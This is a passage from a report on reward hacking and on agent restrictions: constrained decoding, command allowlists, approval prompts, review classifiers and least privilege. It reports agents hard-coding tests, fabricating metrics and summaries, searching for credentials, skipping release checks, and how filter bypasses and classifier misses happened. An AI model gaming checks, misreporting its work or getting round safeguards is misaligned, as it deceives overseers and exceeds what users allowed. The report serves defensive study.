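The tasks also differ in how high honest work can score. In the traffic task, blocking the ramp scored higher than any considerate driving the smaller networks had found, so extra capability led to the exploit. In *SpecBench*, a correct program passes every visible test and no cheat can score higher, so extra capability makes the honest solution achievable. One agent instead produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs, which is almost exactly the hard-coding policy. If this explanation is right, a restriction is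 more likely to remove exploits where honest work can reach the top score and the agent can do that work.

### Too many action sequences

A real agent has far more than four policies. If it chooses among 20 commands at each of 50 steps, it can produce about 10^65 sequences, not counting variations in what it writes inside each command. Language models also usually sample their outputs, which makes their policies stochastic. One might therefore object that results about finite sets are irrelevant to real agents.

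This objection to the finite-set theorem is largely right. The theorem applies to finite sets of any size, but the safe proxy it guarantees might be useless to a designer, because it might differ from the true reward only in tying one pair of policies out of an enormous number.

The reasoning in the four-policy example still holds with more policies, because it depends on which policy within the agent's reach scores highest, not on how many there are. A single restriction can also remove a whole class of sequences, however large, such as every sequence that writes to the grader. Each row of the example can stand for a class like that, represented by its best-scoring member. It is hard to know which class comes next, and some classes are hard to remove with any rule about tools, because an agent hard-codes answers with the same file editor it uses to write legitimate code.

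*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of unhackability to only two policies: the one that maximises the current proxy and a reference policy. If that pair is unhackable, the first policy cannot score higher than the reference on the proxy while scoring lower on the true reward. This guarantee is much weaker than one covering all policies, but it is closer to the decision a designer faces before replacing one agent with another.

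The size of the agent's toolkit still matters for evaluation. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) assume that every tool adds at least one thing to check, and that a fixed share of tool pairs adds another. If each tool and each pair adds one, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 20 tools give 210. An evaluator that can check five things per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 100 of the 210. They prove that coverage falls towards zero as the number of tools grows, unless evaluation resources grow as fast as the square of that number. This supports keeping tool lists short, but it rests on assumptions about how tools interact, not on measurements. The paper also counts neglect of any unmeasured quality as reward hacking, which is a broader category than exploits.

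The best reply to the objection comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose guarantee depends on how far a policy strays from a base policy instead of on how many policies exist. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward in the base policy's behaviour, and D a measure of how differently the new policy behaves (the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does). With both gains measured in standard deviations of reward under the base policy,

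true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r.

If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5 when D is 1. When D is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the one it replaced. The bound also requires that the new policy do only things the base policy sometimes does. That condition works like an allowlist, but it isn't enough by itself, because D also depends on how often the agent does each permitted thing.

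Their insulin experiment shows that a limit on single actions can miss a harmful policy. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, each action stays close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the choice of actions gave a true reward of −74,800, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. Penalising differences in the states reached, together with the actions taken there, raised it to −47,600. Both penalised results come from the best-performing penalty strength, which a designer without access to the true reward would have had to guess. Laidlaw and colleagues are also sceptical of hard constraints as a general answer, because specifying the constraints can be as difficult as specifying the reward.

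## Grammar-constrained decoding and the content it cannot check

A format is much easier to write down as a constraint than good behaviour is. A designer can list the fields a report must have and the type of value each one takes, and grammar-constrained decoding then stops a model from completing any report that breaks those rules. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer it. The developer supplies a schema, usually for JSON, a text format made up of named fields and values. The provider compiles this schema into a grammar that limits what the model can write next.

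### How masking works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Grammar-constrained decoding adds a check every time the model is about to write one:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. A parser, which tracks how the text so far fits the grammar, marks the tokens that could still lead to a valid output.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the masking step.
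4. The decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token at random according to them, and starts again.

Let p(v) be the model's probability for token v, given everything written so far, and let A be the set of tokens that the parser allows. The decoder then picks v with probability

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in A, and 0 if it is not,

where Z is the sum of p(u) over all tokens u in A.

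The parser has to check unfinished text, so an ordinary compiler, which checks whole programs, can't replace it. Checking the entire vocabulary at each step can be slow, so Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, draw one token, check it, and draw again if it fails. This gives the same probabilities as checking the entire vocabulary. With a small model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time.

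### Why masking changes the odds

Masking removes invalid outputs, but it can also change the relative probabilities of the valid ones. Suppose a grammar accepts only two replies, "tests passed" and "run failed", and each word is one token. Without the mask, the model starts with "tests" 60% of the time and "run" 40% of the time. After "tests", it continues with "skipped" 95% of the time and "passed" 5% of the time. After "run", it continues with "failed" 90% of the time.

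At the first step, both words can lead to a valid reply, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 60% and 40%. At the second step, the grammar allows only one word after either first word, and rescaling gives that word a probability of 1.

| Reply | Writing freely | Valid replies only | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests passed | 3% | 8% | 60% |
| run failed | 36% | 92% | 40% |
| tests skipped | 57% | – | 0% |
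| run, then another word | 4% | – | 0% |

The "valid replies only" column is the model's own distribution conditioned on valid outputs. One way to get it is to let the model write freely and discard every invalid reply, which here is 61% of them. With a strict grammar and a long output, nearly every reply would be discarded.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) aimed to sample from that distribution with less waste. The exact method multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing unconstrained from that token, would produce a valid output. For "tests" that is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and for "run" it is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which rescale to 8% and 92%. Masking in effect treats the 0.05 and the 0.9 as 1.

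They found the same distortion in a real model. When asked for a string of ones and zeros ending in 1, Mixtral produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. About half the time, the model started with 0 and had to complete the string as 00000. Only 30% of its strings ended in 1.

Computing the exact chances is intractable for a real model. Park and colleagues estimate them by sampling repeatedly and recording how much probability the grammar cuts off along each path, and they prove that the estimates converge on the correct values. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes a method that requires less computation. The method learns an approximate correction from 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, using the parser's state as a summary of the text so far.

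Even a perfect correction would not make the output true. If the tests were skipped, the corrected decoder would still report a failed run 92% of the time, because the grammar does not allow an accurate reply.

### What the guarantee covers

Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees that a completed output is well formed. The model may still run out of time or space before it completes one, and the contents of a well-formed output may be false.

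Suppose a coding agent has to end each job by filling in a field called "tests_passed", and the schema allows only true or false. The machine has no test program, so the agent cannot run the tests. Without the schema, the model would give a probability of 0.92 to words that begin an explanation of the problem, 0.06 to "true" and 0.02 to "false". The schema rules out the explanation, so after rescaling the model writes "true" 75% of the time and "false" 25%. Both answers are misleading, since even "false" suggests that the tests ran and failed.

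The designer could replace the field with one that accepts "passed", "failed" or "unable to run". If the 0.92 moves to "unable to run", the report is accurate 92% of the time. But the new value also gives an agent an easy excuse for not running tests, so the designer would want an independent record of whether the tests could have run.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of masking depends on whether the grammar allows the correct answer, which is where the two schemas differ. If the grammar allows it, masking divides the answer's probability by Z at each step. Since Z is never more than 1, the probability stays the same or rises. If the grammar excludes it, the probability drops to zero, as happens with the true-or-false field.

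The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's earlier reasoning are fixed, and it covers only the probability of the correct answer. Masking can raise the probability of a wrong answer much more. In the two-word example, if the run failed, masking raises the correct reply from 36% to 40% but the false "tests passed" from 3% to 60%. Many of the wrong replies would have been malformed without the mask, so software could have rejected them, but masking makes them valid reports.

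### Fields that a model must fill

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether requiring a model to fill a field leads it to invent a value. It gave 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked what people were saying. Any definite claim about what the replies said had to be invented. Only the answer format varied: ordinary prose, a JSON schema that accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in each field, or a JSON schema that required a real value.

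| Model | Prose | Schema with a way out | Schema with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The percentages show how many answers contained made-up information, in most cases out of 40 answers. GPT-5.5 is the clearest case, because it was almost always honest until the schema allowed no honest answer. Haiku and Opus kept their rates low mainly by breaking the format, and Haiku refused in prose all 40 times.

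In these runs the schema was only a request in the prompt, so a model could ignore it. Masking makes a refusal in prose impossible. Usman repeated the test with masking on five open-weight models, and they invented answers 98–100% of the time when the schema gave them no way to decline to answer and 100% of the time when it did. None of the five used "insufficient evidence" or an empty value for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction, although two of them did so 12 times for a less important field.

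Those five models had already invented answers in 82–100% of their prose replies, so masking could hardly have raised that rate. Usman did not try masking on the models that refused, so we don't know what Haiku would write if it could not refuse. That case is the closest to the "tests_passed" example.

Whether the model invented content depended heavily on the type of field. In a second set of tests, GPT-5.5 had to describe a customer's phone call without a transcript. It invented a value for the sentiment field, which accepted only listed values, in 20 of 20 trials. It never invented a quotation from the customer, because that field accepted any text and the model wrote that no quote was available. Four models given the transcript filled in every field correctly, so they could do the task.

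Telling a model not to guess was less effective than changing the schema. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment reduced invented sentiment in prose answers from 39% to 4%, but it had no effect on four of six models when the schema required a value. That comparison had only 10 trials per model, and all the documents were synthetic.

An option to decline also helps only if the model uses it. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) studied three small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, that had to pick one of ten tools or answer "None". Half of the requests suited none of the tools. Masking restricted the answer to the ten names and "None", so the models could always decline. Compared with unrestricted output, masking made the models better at picking the right tool in all six combinations of model and language. But it made them worse at declining in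 four of the six, by as much as 29.5 percentage points, and clearly better in none.

Lee also describes an experiment by another group in which a JSON grammar stopped every open-weight model tested from calling tools. The grammar forbade the bracket that some of the models use to begin a tool call. An agent under such a grammar could not run its tests but would still have to fill in the field about them.

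### Fabrications that pass a format check

A schema that allows no honest value forces a false report. Agents also fabricate when honest values are available, as with the invented accuracy figures and the invented summary described earlier. Those agents weren't using constrained decoding. They wrote files with ordinary tools and a program checked the files afterwards, so the cases show that a format check can miss fabricated content.

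The figures came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Thaman had asked to prepare data, choose features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. The agent worked out that the checker never opened the saved model, so an empty file would pass, and it chose figures that were plausible for the mix of classes in the data. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. The submission passed every automated check, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed it. A grammar requiring three decimals between 0 and 1 would have accepted the same figures.

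The summary was free text, so Claude Sonnet 3.7 could presumably have written that the file was empty and still passed the check. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues counted a passing answer as gaming only if it did not mention that the task description was missing. An "unable to run" value would have added nothing, because the agent could already report the problem and invented a summary instead.

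Grammar constraints remove some exploits. Thaman's list of exploits that target the grader's parser includes ambiguous formatting and stray tokens, and a tight grammar could rule out most of these. The list also includes minimal JSON that passes a shallow check but omits the real content. A grammar would still allow this, and Thaman did not test whether agents would switch to it.

Models can also produce correctly formatted output with wrong content when they aren't gaming anything. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information into JSON. Every model produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Turning on schema enforcement for three models changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

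### Constraints that check types

A constraint can cover types as well as format. In many programming languages, each value has a type, such as number or text, and the compiler rejects a program that uses the wrong one. Mündler and colleagues built a parser that tracks types in TypeScript code so that the decoder masks any token that can't lead to a well-typed program. They tested it on six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters.

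Each model attempted 159 short programming problems four times. Without the type constraint, 292 programs failed to compile. A perfect syntax check alone would have fixed 33 of them. The type constraint cut the failures to 94. On a second set of 384 problems, it cut them from 248 to 117.

Many of the remaining failures were programs the model never finished. In one case the parser blocked an operation that did not exist, and the model kept adding text conversions until it reached its length limit.

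The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative average of 3.5%. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, it rose from 69.5% to 71.2% on the smaller set. Across both sets, the constraint got 26 of that model's failed programs to compile. Of these, 17 were correct and 9 were well typed but wrong.

The design also didn't test whether the constraint harms programs that would compile without it. The parser didn't support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and applied the constraint only to the failures. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same constraint to every program. At the least random setting, the share of correct programs from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 82.3% to 72.3%. The unconstrained models did better in nearly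 every comparison.

The parser rejected 982 of the 4,231 valid programs that the smallest model had written without the constraint and that compiled without errors. One of them called a function named isPalindrome before defining it, which the parser didn't support. Under the constraint, the model had already written "is", so it completed the name as isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. The resulting program was well typed but no longer checked for palindromes. As with the blocked tool in the four-policy example, the restriction blocked the correct option and left the model with a permitted one that did the wrong thing.

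Biagiola and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch by training the models with a reward for any program that passed the type check. On the smaller problem set, the share of freely written programs that passed rose from 72% to 92%. But the share of the smallest model's freely written programs that were correct fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. They attribute the drop to the reward, which favoured well-typed programs whether or not they worked.

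A complete grammar, meaning one that accepts every valid output, did much better. For TOML, a configuration file format, it raised the smallest model's exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1% and left an 80-billion-parameter model unchanged at 62.5%. Removing one optional feature from the grammar, the space before an equals sign, cut the large model's score to 1.9%, mostly because the model failed to finish its output.

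### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether format restrictions also make models worse at questions they could otherwise answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with several ways of requiring a format. Models generally did worse on reasoning tasks under stricter formats, but often did better at classification, where a restricted list of answers helps.

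Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On one task, every JSON reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the answer before the reasoning, so the model couldn't work through the problem first. With a newer model, GPT-4o mini, and a full schema, accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 94.6% to 91.7%. Accuracy at joining the last letters of several words rose from 83.1% to 86.1%.

Later work tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that asking for a format lowered the scores of six open-weight models by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it by masking lowered them by a further 1.6. Most of the recent closed models they tested lost little or nothing when asked for a format. Nguyen and colleagues compared masking with free writing in eleven open-weight models,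 using the same prompt and expected format for both, and found that masking did as well or better.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Asking three models for JSON changed their scores by −3.4 to +5.7 points. Masking then lowered one model's score by 1.2 points, another's by 4.4, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3.

Scoring probably explains some of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if software can't extract it in the required format, which favours masking. Tam and colleagues used a language model to find the answer however it was written, which removes that advantage. The studies also tested different models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that performance drops more in small models because they need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid schema forces those steps into fields designed for software. The evidence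 doesn't support a single figure for how much masking reduces performance, so a developer would have to measure it for the model and schema in use.

A common remedy is to let the model reason in free text before filling in the form, which recovered most of the lost accuracy in *The Format Tax*. But the form still accepts the same values, so a model that correctly reasons that it could not run the tests still has to write "true" or "false" if those are the only options.

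## Tool allowlists, command filters and approval prompts

Command filters restrict what an agent can run, and they have a weakness similar to that of schemas, which restrict what it can report. Most filters allow or block a command based on its text, but the same text can have very different effects.

### One command through the filter

Suppose an agent in Claude Code proposes to run a project's tests with a five-minute limit and then save its changes to the version history. It writes both steps as one line for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. One of the user's rules allows the test command, and another requires confirmation before saving.

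The harness first splits the line into separate commands, as Anthropic documents. It then strips certain wrappers, such as the time limit, so that the rule for tests still matches. It checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. Here the test command matches the allow rule but the save command matches the ask rule, so the harness asks the user to approve the line. If either command had matched a deny rule, the harness would have refused to run the line. It would have run the line without asking only if allow rules or a built-in list of read-only commands had covered every part.

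The user can approve the line once, reject it, or approve it and choose not to be asked again, which saves an allow rule for later sessions in the same project. The harness also prompts the user about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

Allow rules match more narrowly than deny rules. A command can begin by setting an environment variable, a named value that programs read when they run. A deny rule still applies whatever the variable is, but an allow rule applies only if the variable is one of a few that Anthropic considers safe.

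### What a rule can match

OpenAI (2026) published some of the rules it uses for Codex inside the company. Each rule has a word pattern, a decision and a written justification. One lets Codex view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without approval, because those commands only read data. Its pattern consists of the program's name and the next two words of the command.

Even the full text of a command may not reveal what it does. The test command in the example runs whatever the project's configuration defines as its tests, and coding agents can usually edit project files without approval. An agent could remove the failing tests and run the same command again, and it would still match the allow rule.

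Gomes and McPeak, who work on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, note in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what is in the file. The user's request matters too. Deleting a folder is routine if the user asked for a clean-up, but a serious mistake if the folder holds the only copy of someone's data.

Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes, but not the same program started another way. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the rules govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start. For example, a rule can stop the agent's file-reading tool from opening a private folder, but a program started from the shell can still open it.

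Other filters rely on labels supplied by a tool's developer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a connected app's tool if the tool is labeled destructive. That rule misses a destructive tool if its developer left out the label.

### Allowlists and denylists

If someone forgets to put a command the agent needs on an allowlist, the work stops or a prompt appears, and the user soon notices. But leaving a dangerous command off a denylist has no effect until the agent uses it.

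Denylists are also hard to complete because a shell usually offers several ways to do the same thing. If eight commands can delete a file and a denylist blocks six of them, the agent can still use the other two to delete any file it could delete before. In the terms used earlier, deletions could be fully displaced to those two commands.

*One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) studies real denylists for terminal agents, collected from GitHub. For each operation, it measures what fraction of the denylists that try to block the operation miss at least one command that can still perform it. It also counts how many commands the list's author would have to add to block the rest.

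Cursor once offered a denylist to stop its agent from running certain commands automatically. Information Security Buzz reported that researchers had found the denylist unreliable and that Cursor planned to drop it. The publication advised users to switch to the allowlist in the meantime.

An allowlist of commands is often less strict than the name suggests. In Claude Code, an unlisted command normally triggers an approval prompt and is blocked only if the user refuses, so an allow rule mainly saves the user from being asked.

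Removing a whole tool is more reliable than blocking some of its uses. If a Claude Code user denies the shell tool by name, the harness removes it from the model's context, so the model can't call it. If the user denies only deletion commands, the shell remains available and the harness has to recognise each deletion attempt to block it. Denying the whole tool resembles removing coils from the tokamak controller.

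### General and narrow tools

A rule that allows an interpreter, a program that runs code written in a language such as Python, allows almost everything that code in that language can do. Even if Python is the only entry on the allowlist, the agent can run code that deletes files, contacts websites or starts other programs, subject only to the operating system's limits.

Such entries are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had interpreter rules that are nearly as broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox.

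Giving an agent a narrow tool does little to restrict it if it also has a general one. For example, a developer might give an agent a web tool that can fetch pages from only one site. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent that also has an unrestricted shell can still use the shell to reach any other site.

Giving an agent only a narrow tool is much more restrictive. Suppose a company gives an agent a single tool that closes a support ticket, given its number. The agent can't issue a refund, email a customer or delete an account, even if a malicious customer tells it to. The tool contains no code for those actions, so nobody has to list every way of requesting them.

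But suppose the company scores the agent on how few tickets are open at the end of the day. Human staff have solved 60 of the 100 tickets in the queue, and the company wants the agent to close only those 60. The agent scores better by closing all 100, and every call it makes is permitted.

If the agent had been given a shell with access to the ticket database instead, it might have emptied the queue by deleting the records. Replacing the shell with the closing tool would prevent that, but the agent could still get the same score by closing the 40 unsolved tickets. The exploit would have moved, but it would do less damage because staff could find and reopen the tickets.

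The company could change the tool so a ticket can't be closed until the customer confirms the problem is solved. This check depends on the ticket's state, not on how the agent words its request. It blocks the exploit as long as the agent can't supply the confirmation itself, but it also leaves tickets open when satisfied customers never reply. Task-specific policies use similar conditions to determine which actions a particular job needs.

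### Two command lists that failed

Security researchers have found flaws in several command filters, usually by imagining an attacker who hides instructions in a project. Two well-documented cases involve lists of supposedly safe commands.

The first flaw was in Codex, which kept a list of commands it could run without approval. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the list included a command for displaying past changes in Git, the standard version-history program. The command normally only reads data, but some of its arguments make it do other things. Codex allowed the command by name without accounting for those arguments, so an attacker could run code without the user's approval. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0, which requires approval for Git commands that can write or destroy data, and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.

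Backslash Security, a security company, lists a later fix in version 0.128.0, released on 30 April 2026, that stopped Codex from automatically approving Git commands written in another form. In September, MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, described a similar problem with PowerShell, a different shell. Codex's parser interpreted one piece of syntax differently from PowerShell itself, so Codex could class a command as safe when it would write a file.

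The second case is Cursor's allowlist. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database published in January 2026, Cursor let some commands built into the shell run without being on the list or approved by the user. An attacker could use them to change environment variables that affect trusted commands. A later command could then match the allowlist but behave differently than the user expected.

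Cursor fixed this in version 2.3. The editor now asks for approval whenever its parser can't classify a command (Lisichkin, 2026, *The Agent Security Paradox*). Cursor also published guidance that discourages relying on allowlists, because users are still at risk if an attacker can predict which commands are allowed.

This was at least the third repair to the same allowlist. Version 1.3 fixed a flaw described in MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), which let an attacker run commands that weren't on the list. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another error in the checking function, which affected versions from 1.3.4 until 2.0.

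The dates suggest that this sequence isn't displacement. Lisichkin's company, Pillar Security, reported the third flaw on 11 August 2025, the same month MITRE described the first, so the repairs to versions 1.3 and 2.0 probably didn't create the third flaw. The allowlist had several openings, and researchers found them one at a time. Because the reports concern attackers, they are weak evidence of how often a gaming agent would find such an opening.

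### Which failures a better rule can fix

Some of these failures came from badly written rules. A user can allow one named script instead of all Python commands, and OpenAI could make its Git rule check the arguments. Checking arguments takes more work, because someone has to learn what each one does and update the rule when the program changes, but it is feasible for a few common commands.

Parser errors can also be fixed, but one fix doesn't cover them all. Asking the user about any command the parser can't classify is a sensible default, but it wouldn't have caught the PowerShell error, where the parser misclassified the command. A narrow tool that takes a ticket number avoids the problem because there is no shell syntax to interpret.

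No rule based only on a command's text can fix the remaining failures, because whether the command's effect is acceptable also depends on the situation, such as the project's files, the environment variables and what the user asked for. If the same command is acceptable in one situation and unacceptable in another, the rule must either allow it in both or block it in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

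The test command is an example, since its text is the same whether the tests are intact or the agent has deleted half of them. Closing a ticket by number is another. Cursor's flaw had both kinds of cause. The shell's built-in commands wrongly skipped the list, which Cursor could fix, but the attack also relied on trusted commands whose behaviour depended on their environment.

Cursor's documentation now calls its allowlist "best-effort, not a security boundary". Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company had already chosen to build a sandbox rather than make the list much more detailed. The sandbox's limits apply however the agent writes a command, but it has gaps too, such as files that a program outside the sandbox later runs.

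### When a person approves each action

A person can consider things that a text rule can't, such as whether the user wanted a folder deleted. An approval prompt can therefore be more precise than a filter, but only if the person stops to think about the request.

Users rarely deny approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its August 2026 post on auto mode reports 97%. But users don't accept everything, since the same post reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work.

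A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 1% of proposed actions are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99%. OpenAI's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of requests. To measure reviewers' attention, someone has to plant a dangerous command and see which reviewers catch it.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands at permission prompts. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment, and once in each session the experimenters replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

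| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

These counts follow from Anthropic's published totals. Adding the human reviewer to the classifier would have caught only six more commands, leaving 110 that passed both. The result may exaggerate how careless developers are in practice, because the testers had no files of their own at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier worked. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, which fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

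*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers about how they review their agents' code and approve their actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Most respondents were very concerned about unsafe commands, but those with greater concern weren't consistently more careful when approving actions. Developers in safety-critical work reported approving without close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

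Frequent prompts can also lead users to remove the restriction. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks or told the shell tool not to ask again about something, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In those sessions, a dangerous command may run without a prompt.

### What replaced constant prompts

Companies first reduced the number of approval prompts. InfoQ (2026) reports that permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox for running ordinary commands. Companies then increasingly sent the remaining prompts to a second model. OpenAI released its Auto-review mode in April 2026, and Anthropic began making its own version, auto mode, the default on several plans in August.

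Cursor made the same change in May 2026. According to its *Run Modes*, on 22 May it stopped offering new users the option to approve every action, and on 29 May it introduced its own Auto-review as the recommended setting. Under Auto-review, commands on the allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can, and a classifier reviews the rest.

These classifiers try to judge what a command will do. Cursor's can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. Anthropic's compares the proposed action with what the user asked for. If the agent tries to run a script it wrote, the classifier considers the script's contents. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because it found that a persuasive explanation could lead the classifier to approve something it should block.

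OpenAI illustrates the effect with a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. After four of the rejections, Codex continued in a way that OpenAI considered safer, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

A classifier's decisions are less predictable than a text rule's. A text rule treats the same command the same way every time, while Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that their classifier might allow six times out of ten and block the other four. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. But testers also misled it into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

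Anthropic's tests show how hard it is to avoid both blocking ordinary actions and missing ones that should be blocked. The first stage of its classifier wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage rechecked whatever the first had flagged, which cut that share to 0.4%. But the second stage also released some actions that the first had been right to flag, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

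Those 52 actions are closer to specification gaming than the attacks on Codex and Cursor are, because Claude was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic also describes what agents did after something stopped them. One couldn't log in to a service and started searching for other credentials. Another failed a check before releasing software and retried with an option that skipped it. In a third case, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it.

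Each agent responded to an obstacle by trying a less acceptable route. Anthropic therefore includes an instruction with every refusal to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns control to the user. OpenAI says Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals, but hasn't published how often the next attempt is another exploit.

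These classifiers also don't cover every kind of exploit. Anthropic designed its classifier to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. It would probably not stop an agent from closing an unsolved support ticket, because doing so destroys nothing, can be reversed and stays within the company's own systems.

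## Least privilege and permissions that follow the task

Command filters and approval prompts judge an action when the agent proposes it. An older approach is to decide in advance what access each program and user needs for the job, and to grant nothing more. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) called this least privilege. An airline booking clerk, for example, has to make and cancel reservations for named passengers but doesn't need a list of everyone on the flight.

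They mainly argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that improper uses of a privilege become less likely when fewer programs hold it. Least privilege might therefore make misuse less harmful, less frequent, or both, and evidence of one effect isn't evidence of the other.

Saltzer and Schroeder didn't promise complete security, because proving that a system prevents all unauthorised use would require anticipating every possible threat. They also warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

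### The confused deputy

A program with legitimate access can also be led to use it for someone else's purpose. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" of this happening at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system folder, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that folder. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

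The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and it couldn't indicate which authority it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have none to give. Only restricting the compiler to writing to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have named the statistics file as the output and destroyed that instead.

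An agent that reads email is in a similar position to the compiler because it has the user's authority to send messages and also reads text written by strangers. The compiler received the file name separately from its instructions, whereas a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text. If the email causes the model to forward the inbox, the mail service receives a valid request with valid credentials. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examines whether common agent frameworks check such requests by default, and traces the failure to the same confusion between naming a thing and having authority over it.

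### What restrictions did to attacks on ordinary software

Ordinary software has a longer record of restrictions than agents do, and the results varied with what each restriction closed off.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied least privilege to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network. The program needed full control of the machine for a few operations, such as checking passwords, but all of its code ran with that control. Provos and his colleagues split it into two processes. One handles all network traffic without special privileges, and the other, called the monitor, performs the sensitive operations on request. The monitor accepts a short list of requests that changes as the login proceeds, and it shuts down if it receives any other request.

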